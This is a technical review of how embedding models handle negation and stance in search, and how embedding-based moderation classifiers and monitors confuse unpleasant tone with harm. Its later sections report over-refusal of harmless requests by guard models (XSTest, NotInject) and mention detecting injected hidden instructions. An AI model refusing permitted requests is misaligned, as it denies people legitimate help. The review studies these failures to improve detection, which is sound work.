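This search should select letters by stance rather than valence. A good retriever would return both a calm letter and a furious one if both oppose the closure. Several research groups have measured how embedding models handle negation and stance, so the evidence is more direct than it is for emotional tone, but almost none of it involves anger or moral judgement.

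### Why a sentence and its negation have similar vectors

Embedding models can give similar vectors to "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have the same subject and nearly the same words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the similarity of such pairs to learning from context, which also places antonyms close together. A statement and its denial occur in much the same contexts. Contrastive training doesn't necessarily correct this, because when the other texts in a batch are about other subjects, the model can find the right match by subject alone, without using the word "not".

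Truong and colleagues compare all-mpnet-base-v2 with a version that they trained further on negation. The figures are cosine similarities with the sentence "Global warming is real":

| Content of the other sentence | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of global warming as a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Claim that the evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Claim that it is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

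The original model gave its highest score to the sentence that flatly contradicts the statement.

A vector may contain information about negation that is too weak to change a ranking. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found this in CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. CLIP ranked images nearly identically for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog", with a correlation of 0.94 across the objects tested. For the "no" queries, it scored an image without the object above one with it only about 12% of the time.

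The researchers then split each query vector into a part explained by the named object and a remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised the 12% to about 66%, so it contained usable information about negation. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it did not help. These results come from image search, so they only suggest what may happen in text embeddings.

### Negation in general-purpose models

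Cao's comparison of sentences with their negations used only simple cases, mostly with "not" added or removed. Cao also ran a harder test, in which a model had to pick the paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates containing negations and antonyms. For "the shop is open", the right choice would be "the shop is not closed", even though "the shop is not open" shares more words with the original. Two older embedding models averaged 33.3%, the same as guessing, and eight newer general-purpose models averaged 58.6%. The best model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 81.8%.

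NevIR, a retrieval benchmark, uses pairs of questions that differ in a negation. Each pair comes with two documents, one answering each question. A model passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions, which random ranking would achieve 25% of the time. In tests by Truong and colleagues, all-mpnet-base-v2 passed 8.1% of the time. A model can score below chance if it ignores the negation, because it then ranks the same document first for both questions and gets one wrong.

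Some errors on tests like these may come from unclear examples. On the generated questions in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), people reached a pairwise accuracy of only about 66%.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* tested longer documents, using a language model to edit them so that they supported the opposite of an original claim. This produced about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. When an edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 58% and a recent Jina model in 56%.

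The dense retrievers therefore barely responded to the reversal, but this is not always an error. The queries were topics that did not ask for one side, so a good search could return both versions. BM25 doesn't account for negation either, and its scores may have changed because the edits removed query words. Two people checked a sample of the edited documents. One judged that 88% no longer supported the original claim, while the other put the figure at 58%.

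The same weakness can affect automatic checks that accept a text when its cosine similarity to a reference is high enough. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines this problem in AI agent systems.

### Re-weighting the vector

Cao's repair is a small adapter that leaves the embedding model unchanged. It gives more weight to the positions in the vector that help distinguish a paraphrase from a negation. Each position k adds one term to a cosine, so its average contribution over a set of training examples is:

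v(k) = average of [term k in cos(text, paraphrase) − term k in cos(text, negation)]

After dividing these values by the largest one, the method computes a weight for each position:

w(k) = e^(a·v(k)) / Σⱼ e^(a·v(j))

The constant a controls how strongly the weights favour negation. In an invented example, the three numbers in a vector stand for topic, polarity and wording:

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the original | Cosine after re-weighting (a = 1) |
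|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.90, 0.20, 0.39) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | (0.90, 0.20, −0.39) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Negation | (0.90, −0.20, 0.39) | 0.92 | 0.47 |

Real embeddings don't separate these properties so neatly, and the gains were smaller. In the eight general-purpose models, average accuracy at choosing a paraphrase over a simple negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. On the harder test with antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7%. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the antonym test by only 2.4 points.

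Using the weights lowered correlation with human similarity ratings from 86.6 to 85.7 on a scale of 100. Cao did not measure the effect on document retrieval, and recommends using the weights only for tasks that depend on negation. A search system would then have to detect which queries need them.

### Retraining on negated and hedged sentences

Truong and colleagues changed the model itself. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. (A hedge expresses uncertainty, as in "I will probably go to school".) Training then pulled each sentence towards its hedged versions and pushed it away from its negated ones, with these results:

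| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.10 | 40.56 |
| Questions that exclude something | 69.29 | 73.09 |
| General retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| Clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |
| Classification | 65.07 | 69.74 |
| Average of 56 general tasks | 58.79 | 57.14 |

The overall average dropped only slightly, but retrieval, the task for which many developers would want the repair, dropped by 17%. The negated sentences seem to be the cause. On a smaller set of tasks, training on them without the hedged sentences cut the retrieval score from 48.46 to 30.88, while training on the hedged sentences alone left it almost unchanged at 48.79.

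Much of the gain in classification came from sentiment tasks. Truong and colleagues suggest this is partly because people use negation to express negative opinions. Training a model to detect negation therefore also made valence easier to read from its vectors. They did not test whether the training also increased valence's influence on search rankings. A developer who wanted to fix negation without increasing evaluative contamination would need to check this.

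Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found a similar loss in four other models. They added negative training examples that reverse a sentence's meaning with a small edit, such as a negation or a change from "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog". Ranking quality on unfamiliar collections fell by 8% to 9% in three small models and by 40% in a larger one. The training lowered the similarity between sentences and their negations, but it separated sentences with swapped roles less clearly.

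Ralev and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because the same cosine has to be high for texts on one subject and low for texts that differ in a crucial detail. Training time was also fixed for each model, so the versions with extra negatives may have seen fewer ordinary examples, which could explain part of the loss.

Other repairs change the scoring without changing the model. *E-SENS* (2026) addresses queries such as "training methods for language models, excluding reinforcement learning". Because the query names the unwanted subject, a retriever tends to match documents about it. *E-SENS* subtracts a penalty from documents that match the excluded part, but this may lower the rank of a relevant document that mentions reinforcement learning only in passing. For image search, Alshehri and colleagues score the object alone and then apply the "no", which ranked an image without the object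 higher 88.7% of the time.

### Retrieving arguments for or against a claim

Negation is only one way to express opposition. "Closing the bridge would send lorries past the school" is an argument against the closure that contains no negative words. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether embedding models can find arguments like this one when a user asks for one side.

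Each query joins an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", to a claim. The retriever embeds the whole query and ranks arguments by cosine similarity. Every argument falls into one of four categories, shown here with invented examples for a query that asks for statements rejecting "The council should close the bridge to cars":

| Category | Right topic? | Right stance? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
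| Positive | Yes | Yes | Closing the bridge would send lorries past the school. |
| Hard negative | Yes | No | Closing the bridge would make it safer for cyclists. |
| Semi-hard negative | No | Yes | A new library would cost more than the town can afford. |
| Easy negative | No | No | A new library would give pupils somewhere to study. |

The researchers tested BGE-Large, Instructor-XL and Qwen3-Embedding-8B before and after fine-tuning. Each training example contained a query, a positive and a hard negative. They tested on claims that were not in the training data and used ten new instructions, five for each side. If a query had R correct arguments in the collection, they measured the share of each category in the top R results, so every wrong result took the place of a correct one.

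| Model | Correct, untuned | Wrong stance, untuned | Correct, tuned | Wrong stance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% | 38.1% | 82.2% | 8.8% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% | 45.9% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% | 39.7% | 95.0% | 2.0% |

This test set has about as many supporting as attacking arguments, so a retriever that always found the right topic but ignored stance would return arguments from the wrong side about half the time. Untuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B did only somewhat better, even though the query stated which side to find. It returned the wrong side more often when the query asked for attacking arguments (43.0%) than when it asked for supporting ones (36.3%).

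Fine-tuning almost removed the problem on this test set, but the wording of the arguments may have made the task unusually easy. In the published examples, the side is explicit in each argument, typically through the phrase "The claim is true because" or "The claim is false because". A model could learn to match "disproving" in the query with "false" in the argument. Someone writing to a newspaper about a bridge would rarely state their position so explicitly.

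### Topical collapse

The tuned models returned more arguments that had the requested stance but concerned a different claim, a shift that Sparacino and colleagues call "topical collapse". On arguments written by GPT-5, these off-topic results rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 7.5% to about 22.7% for Instructor-XL. On AVeriTeC, a dataset based on real-world claims that fact-checkers had examined, they rose from 9.3% to 29.2% for the Qwen model.

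Fine-tuning still increased the share of correct results on most test sets. On AVeriTeC, the Qwen model's wrong-stance results fell from 33.0% to 3.0%, and its correct results rose from 53.1% to 65.0%. But on a small medical set of 14 claims about treating brain tumours, correct results fell from 66.6% to 63.9%, because fine-tuning added more off-topic results than it removed wrong-stance ones.

The following invented example shows how too much weight on stance can cause this. The query again asks for arguments against closing the bridge. Each document's score is its topic match plus a weight times its stance match. A "blunt" document states its side explicitly but is not necessarily angry.

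| Document | Topic match | Stance match | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the closure, subtle | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| For the closure, blunt | 0.62 | −0.20 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Against a new library, blunt | 0.40 | +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

With no weight on stance, the document supporting the closure ranks first. The correct document ranks first only for weights between 0.08 and 0.8, and at a weight of 1 the blunt attack on the library ranks above it. Another query would have a different range, so no single weight is likely to suit every search.

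### Measuring the effect of single words

To find out why the errors changed, Sparacino and colleagues removed one word at a time from the query. For a query Q, a document D and a word w, the effect is:

Δ(w) = sim(Q without w, D) − sim(Q, D)

If removing "rejecting" raises a document's score, the word had been holding that score down. Relative instruction sensitivity (RIS) and relative claim sensitivity (RCS) compare the total effect of the instruction's words with that of the claim's words:

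RIS = Σ |Δ(w)| over instruction words / (Σ |Δ(w)| over all words + ε)

RCS = Σ |Δ(w)| over claim words / (Σ |Δ(w)| over all words + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the two shares add up to about 1. Directional impact (DI) keeps the sign and averages over only the n stance words in the instruction, such as "rejecting":

DI = (1/n) × Σ Δ(w) over stance words

DI should be above zero for a hard negative, because removing the stance word removes the reason to score it low. It should be below zero for a positive example.

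On the held-out data, fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's DI for hard negatives from about 0.04 to 0.24 and lowered its DI for positives from −0.01 to −0.20. The stance word, which had hardly affected scores before, now moved them strongly in the right direction. But RCS fell from 75% to 64%, which the researchers interpret as a loss of attention to the topic.

RCS is a share, so it cannot support that interpretation on its own. If the claim's words have a total effect of 0.18 and the instruction's words 0.06, RCS is 75%. If training then raises the instruction's effect to 0.10, RCS falls to 64% even though the claim's effect has not changed. Total effects for each part of the query would show which had changed. In the one query that the paper shows in detail, about whether Shakespeare wrote the plays attributed to him, the effect of the topic words did fall almost to zero. The researchers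 also caution that removing a word can disturb a query's grammar, which may itself change the score.

### Balanced training and inverted arguments

The first round of training used only hard negatives, so every example rewarded attention to stance, but few directly tested topic. Sparacino and colleagues therefore tried equal numbers of hard, semi-hard and easy negatives. The semi-hard negatives have the right stance, so a model can reject them only by topic.

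A further version replaced half of the hard negatives with arguments that Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten to take the opposite side. In one example, the original argument is that Atlantis was not real because archaeologists have found no trace of it. In the rewrite, the same lack of evidence "fails to definitively disprove" that Atlantis existed. The average word overlap in such pairs was 0.59, compared with 0.09 for ordinary opposing arguments, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two arguments. This leaves the model with fewer accidental differences to learn from.

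The table shows the results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B on AVeriTeC and on a general set of 750 claims:

| Test set and training | Correct | Wrong stance | Off topic, right stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, untuned | 62.8% | 33.5% | 2.3% |
| General, hard negatives only | 82.4% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| General, mixed | 83.5% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| General, mixed with inverted arguments | 84.5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
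| AVeriTeC, untuned | 53.1% | 33.0% | 9.3% |
| AVeriTeC, hard negatives only | 65.0% | 3.0% | 29.2% |
| AVeriTeC, mixed | 65.5% | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| AVeriTeC, mixed with inverted arguments | 67.0% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

Both changes helped, but most of the collapse on AVeriTeC remained. Each reduction in off-topic results came with slightly more stance errors, and the trade-off was much worse in the smaller models. On the general set, the final version of the training cut BGE-Large's off-topic results from 20.7% to 8.5% but raised its stance errors from 12.4% to 23.2%. Instructor-XL's correct results fell from 70.2% to 63.0%.

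The inverted arguments may also still allow the easiest shortcut, which is to tell the two sides apart by one word. In the Atlantis example, the opening changes from "The claim is false because" to "The claim is true because".

Adding BM25 to the score with a weight of 0.15 reduced the Qwen model's off-topic results on AVeriTeC from 26.2% to 20.6% and raised its correct results from 67.0% to 70.1%. But stance errors rose from 4.2% to 7.0%, because BM25 does not measure which side a text takes.

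### A reranker that restored the errors

Sparacino and colleagues found that a reranker can miss that an argument takes the wrong side, even though it reads the query and the document together. They tested Qwen3-Reranker-8B without further training. It reduced stance errors only from 39.7% to 38.5% when reranking results from the untuned Qwen embedding model. When reranking results from the tuned model, it raised stance errors from 2.0% to 35.3% and cut the share of correct results from 95.0% to 64.5%.

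The reranker also removed every off-topic argument with the right stance, which had made up 2.5% of the tuned model's results. It therefore judged topic well but stance poorly, and its scores replaced the order that fine-tuning had produced. In the experiments on informal and misspelled questions, reranking helped because the relevant passages had only slipped down the list. Here, the same preference for topical relevance made the results worse.

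Other rerankers may do better. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of retrieval model on NevIR and on questions that exclude something. Only rerankers that read the query and document together, and large language models that rank a whole list, did reasonably well on both. Truong and colleagues scored 74.0% on NevIR by asking Llama 3 8B which of two documents was more relevant, compared with 40.6% for their retrained embedding model. A model that reads both texts together can detect a reversal, but it must also take the reversal into account when ranking.

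Ralev and colleagues found a similar difference between methods that compare texts token by token. A simple method, which matches each query token with its most similar token in the document, improved search results but gave reversed sentences nearly the same score as identical ones. A small network trained on the full grid of token similarities reliably distinguished the two. They recommend using the embedding to find candidates and a separately trained model to check their exact meaning.

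### When stance and mood disagree

None of these experiments varied stance and valence independently, so it is unknown whether a model trained to detect opposition would also respond to anger. It might, because opposition and negative wording often occur together. A model that associated negative words with opposition would rank an angry call to close the bridge too low for someone seeking support for the closure and too high for someone seeking objections.

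Four versions of each argument would be enough to test whether a model associates anger with opposition: calm support, angry support, calm opposition and angry opposition. All four should be similar in length, and the calm and angry versions of each side should give the same reasons. If both angry versions score lower than their calm counterparts on a query that asks for support, the model may associate anger with opposition, or it may score calm text higher whatever the query. A second query that asks for objections would separate these explanations. The angry versions should score higher than the calm ones if the model associates anger with opposition, and lower again if it scores calm text higher in general.

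## Moderation classifiers and monitors built on embeddings

A moderation system has to tell harmful texts from merely unpleasant ones. A threat and a victim's account of the same threat share a subject, much of their vocabulary and a grim mood, but only the threat should lead to a sanction. Systems built on embeddings approach this in two ways. A classifier passes a text's embedding through a small trained layer that scores it for harm. A monitor works without such a layer, flagging a text because of where its embedding lies, for example close to known scams or far from normal traffic.

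### A linear layer on a frozen embedding

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe a classifier that screens requests before they reach a language model. BGE-small, an off-the-shelf embedding model, turns each request into 384 numbers. The simplest of the seven classifiers they tried on these vectors is logistic regression, which computes:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

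Here x is the embedding, w holds one learned weight for each number in it, b is a learned constant and p is the estimated probability of harm. The system blocks a request when p reaches a threshold, which is 0.25 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The system's main advantage is speed. The whole check takes about 38 milliseconds, compared with 255 for Llama Guard 2, a filter built on a generative model.

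The embedding model in this design is frozen, so training changes only the classifier on top of it. Developers can instead fine-tune the encoder that produces the vectors, or prompt a generative model to classify the text. Fine-tuning can make an encoder represent harm more distinctly, but a classifier on a frozen embedding can use only what the vectors already contain. Only tests of frozen embeddings therefore show directly how tone affects this design, and most published audits cover other kinds of system.

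Training picks the weights that best separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones, using any pattern that helps. Suppose that a training set has equal numbers of both, and that the vectors contain two signs:

- a sign of an attack on someone, present in 80% of the harmful texts and, by mistake, in 20% of the harmless ones;
- an unpleasant tone, present in 90% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones.

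Let each sign count as +1 when present and −1 when absent. If the two signs occur independently within each class, the weights that minimise the training loss are:

w(attack) = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4

w(tone) = log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2

The constant b is 0. Tone gets the larger weight because it predicts the labels better in this training set, although tone is not part of any moderation rule.

### Four combinations of harm and tone

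The weights give these results for the four possible combinations:

| Kind of text | Example | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile abuse | A threat full of insults | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| Politely worded abuse | A courteous argument that people of one faith should not be allowed to teach | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Distressing but harmless text | A victim's report, a quoted slur, or counter-speech (a reply that challenges hate) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
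| Ordinary text | A question about bus times | −3.6 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag the victim's report and let the polite abuse through. It would still classify about 90% of the texts in a test set from the same source correctly, because tone and harm rarely diverge there. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so an audit needs a separate error rate for each combination of tone and harm.

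Better training data or a clearer sign of attack would help. If the harmless examples were unpleasant as often as the harmful ones, the weight for tone would be log(0.9/0.9), which is zero. If the sign of attack were right 99% of the time, its weight would be 4.6 and would outweigh tone.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) explains that hate speech often mentions protected groups, so toxicity classifiers learn to treat the names of those groups as signs of toxicity and wrongly flag neutral or anti-racist comments. Tone could mislead classifiers in the same way, and even more easily, because developers train many embedding models on sentiment and toxicity tasks that make tone prominent in the vectors.

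### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (2020) was the first systematic test of several of these combinations. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate, some of whom complained that moderation systems flag people for quoting abuse to condemn it. The researchers then wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, with each group testing one kind of hateful or harmless expression. Five trained annotators checked each case.

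They tested two versions of BERT, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial services whose architecture was not public: Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases that the BERT models and Perspective classified correctly:

| Type of test case | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
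| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Implicit contempt for a group | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Dislike of objects, such as cauliflower | Harmless | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
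| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |

SiftNinja labelled nearly everything harmless and recognised only 9% of the hateful cases.

A classifier that relied on unpleasant tone would make the same errors on counter-speech and negated hate. But in the last three rows, the models almost never flagged swearing or complaints about vegetables, which are unpleasant, and often flagged friendly sentences about protected groups. Names of groups and phrases typical of hate speech seem to have mattered more than tone. The models are also old, and none is known to have used frozen embeddings.

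### Audits of commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 with about five million queries. Amazon's service used models based on BERT and Google's used PaLM 2, a generative model, while the other companies did not disclose their model type. The table gives error rates on two of the four datasets. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements, and HateXplain consists of short posts. Half the texts in each set are hateful, implicitly in ToxiGen and explicitly in HateXplain, and the other half are harmless.

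| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

(The miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen does not fit the reported accuracy of 70.3%, which would imply about 54%.)

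Every service missed more hate when it was implicit and flagged more harmless texts among the explicit posts. This pattern is expected from systems that respond to alarming vocabulary, but the two datasets also differ in source, length and labelling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers masked parts of misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", were among the largest contributors to false alarms. Some pleasant words, including "lucky", "health" and "brave", contributed to hateful texts being missed. This suggests that valence affects the scores, but the influential words also include neutral ones such as "steel" and "chapter".

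Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by apparent cause. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms, and neutral statements that named a group made up 6% to 27%. Pleasant words accounted for 4% to 9% of the missed hate, while implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28%. Agreement between the two readers was only moderate to substantial, so these shares are approximate.

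*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) likewise found that rewording a text can change the verdicts of four commercial services, even when its meaning stays mostly the same.

A newer audit, Tuzhykov (2026) in *SITO*, found far fewer false alarms when testing Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The vendor does not disclose the deployed system's architecture. Language models wrote the 2,332 test messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned and funded the study, but Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

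The service made few errors on harmless messages, even though Tuzhykov designed most of them to be difficult:

| Harmless message | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful message edited slightly to make it harmless | 10 of 171 (5.8%) |
| Legitimate message on the same topic as a harmful one | 8 of 624 (1.3%) |
| Warning or educational text | 0 of 133 |
| Victim's account of a past incident | 0 of 126 |
| Unrelated everyday message | 0 of 99 |

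The victims' accounts are the closest match to distressing but harmless text, and the service passed all 126. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The missed harm also gives little support to the idea that this service relies on unpleasant tone. Tuzhykov counted a message as harmful if a moderator should see it, which includes reports of harm that is still going on. The service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 89.9% from victims of ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of reports from bystanders, many of which presumably make unpleasant reading. (The service has special settings for such reports, which the main test did not use.)

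Politely worded abuse was harder to catch, with recall of 88.2% for subtle harm and 93.6% for overt harm. Among the subtypes, recall was lowest for "love bombing" (58.8%), in which a scammer overwhelms someone with affection. These messages are harmful but pleasant, so a classifier that relied on negative tone would tend to miss them. But each subtype had only 21 to 37 cases, and affectionate messages may also be hard to classify because they do not yet ask for anything.

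Stigma about mental illness is another example of harm without hostile wording. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that ready-made sentiment and hate-speech classifiers gave results unrelated to whether a text was stigmatising. Toxicity scores did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.60. A randomly chosen stigmatising text therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen non-stigmatising one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The targeted-sentiment classifier was a fine-tuned encoder, so we can infer little about frozen embeddings from its result.

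### Harmless requests with alarming words

Chatbot developers test for a similar error with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A harmless request might ask how to "kill" a computer process. Nearly all recent results come from generative models.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests a generative model with a detector that reads the model's internal states. Together they refused 15.56% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 12.22% without the detector, but only 0.74% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. Two other defences kept refusals of ordinary questions below 1% but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed almost all of these added refusals.

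Other guards make fewer such errors, but a low error rate on harmless text means little without the miss rate on harmful text, since reducing one can increase the other. Arbiter, the generative guard described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.80% of harmless XSTest requests. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of the harmless requests but complied with about 41% of the harmful ones.

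*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how false alarms change with the number of alarming words. It used NotInject, a set of harmless requests containing one, two or three words that are typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.00% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

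Another guard, Granite, went from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. The steady rise suggests that some models add up suspicious words, but LLaDA-Guard avoids this. However, the trigger words are suspicious rather than unpleasant. For example, "kill" in a question about computers expresses no anger. These tests measure sensitivity to vocabulary, and the models may or may not be similarly sensitive to emotional tone.

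False alarms also occur without alarming words. For *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), researchers collected up to 5,000 short, harmless comments that each generative model had called toxic, though none contained offensive terms. To find out which topics each model associated with toxicity, they then asked it to imagine who might have written each comment and in what situation.

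Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the moderation rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested generative models with several written rules. One rule concerns how intense and prominent a text's sensitive expressions are, so strong wording is relevant to the decision. Another prohibits only usable instructions for causing harm, but models sometimes blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure.

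### The closest test of tone

No published audit seems to isolate tone in a classifier built on frozen embeddings, and the closest experiment used a fine-tuned encoder. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) studied a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on more than 1.8 million online comments. The model gave "I saw these people" a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised this to 0.56, while "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01.

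To check whether this held more generally, the researchers put 100 adjectives from each of five levels of valence into the sentence "They are ..." and added these sentences to random tweets. Very negative adjectives raised the toxicity probability by 0.22 on average and negative ones by 0.12. Neutral and positive adjectives changed it by 0.01 or less.

For each level of valence, they also averaged the model's vectors for 50 example sentences to get a direction, then calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise the toxicity score of each of 1,000 texts. The directions for very negative adjectives would raise the score for 87% of the texts on average, and those for neutral and positive adjectives would raise it for none.

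This classifier had therefore learned to use negative sentiment. But calling people terrible insults them, which is part of what toxicity means, so the experiment changes content as well as tone. As in HateCheck, the target of the negative words mattered. When the sentence was about "these things" instead of people, the classifier was not sensitive to sentiment at any level.

Names of groups could also outweigh sentiment. When the sentences were about gay people, Black people or Muslims, even very positive adjectives tended to raise the scores for toxicity and insults. When they were about disabled people, the classifier did not respond to negative adjectives. If the calm and angry texts in an audit of tone mentioned different groups, auditors could easily confuse the effect of the group names with the effect of tone.

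The same test would be simpler on a frozen embedding with a linear layer. A small step along v changes z at the rate w · v, which is the same for every text. A developer could also measure the effect of tone directly by embedding a calm and a distressed version of the same harmless report:

Δz = w · x(distressed) − w · x(calm)

The constant b cancels out. As in the retrieval audit, the developer would compare Δz with the shift caused by a neutral paraphrase and the shift caused by replacing the report with a real threat.

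### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms, because most messages are harmless. Suppose that 1% of a million messages are harmful and that 5% of the rest are distressing. A classifier wrongly flags 10% of the distressing messages and 1% of the other harmless ones:

| Harmless messages | Number | Error rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing | 49,500 | 10% | 4,950 |
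| Other | 940,500 | 1% | 9,405 |
| Total | 990,000 | 1.45% | 14,355 |

Distressing messages make up 5% of harmless traffic but cause about a third of the false alarms. If the classifier also catches 90% of the 10,000 harmful messages, moderators receive 9,000 correct flags and 14,355 false alarms, so 39% of the flags are correct. Reducing the false alarm rate on harmless distressing messages to 1% would raise this to 48%.

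The overall error rate of 1.45% doesn't show this imbalance, and the relevant figure for someone whose account of abuse gets blocked is 10%.

The accuracy of flags depends as much on the mix of messages as on the classifier. On a support forum where half of the harmless messages are distressing, the same error rates would produce 54,450 false alarms, 91% of them on distressing messages, and only 14% of flags would be correct.

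With the published error rates of 15.56% and 0.74% from *Beyond the Prompt* in place of the invented ones, the 5% of messages that are distressing would cause 53% of the false alarms. Those rates come from chatbot requests chosen because they sound alarming, so they are probably too high for ordinary distressing messages. If the rate were 3% for distressing messages, the highest rate consistent with Tuzhykov's 126 victims' accounts, and stayed at 1% for other messages, distressing messages would cause about 14% of the false alarms.

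Tuzhykov made a similar calculation from the results on English text, assuming that 1% of messages were harmful. In the three categories where the service had raised false alarms, 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct. It had raised none in the other three, but each had only 115 to 118 harmless test messages, so the proportion of correct flags could still be as low as one in five. Most of the harmless test messages resembled harmful ones, so these figures may be too low for ordinary traffic.

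### Monitors based on similarity, clusters and drift

The simplest monitor compares each new text with a collection of known misuse and flags it if the highest similarity passes a threshold:

score(x) = highest value of cos(x, k) for any known example k

This monitor needs no training, and an operator can add a new scam to the collection as soon as somebody reports it. The monitor has no learned weights, so it cannot learn either to rely on tone or to ignore it. If every example in the collection is hostile, a furious customer's message will be somewhat closer to the examples than a calm customer's. A victim's description of a scam will also be close to examples of that scam, because the subject is the same.

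Some moderation systems use similarity only to find precedents. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests a set-up in which a model receives five labelled posts that are semantically similar to the one it has to judge. These precedents improved both the decisions and the probability estimates of one model, Jev. But if the search returned five abusive posts for an angry but harmless complaint, they could lead the model to misjudge it. A balanced collection that includes angry but harmless posts would reduce that risk.

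Clustering helps operators find patterns of use they did not know to look for. Software groups the vectors of many conversations, and an analyst or a language model describes each group from a sample. As in OpenAI's food review example, some groups may share a mood rather than a purpose. A cluster of "frustrated users" might mix billing complaints with threats, while politely worded misuse goes unnoticed among ordinary requests.

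Drift monitors detect movement away from a reference. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) applies this approach to finding hidden instructions in text. Its test set had 25,801 pairs of clean texts and 25,802 pairs in which one text was clean and the other contained inserted instructions. The method automatically sets its threshold to flag at most 3% of the clean pairs, and it flagged 2.93% on average.

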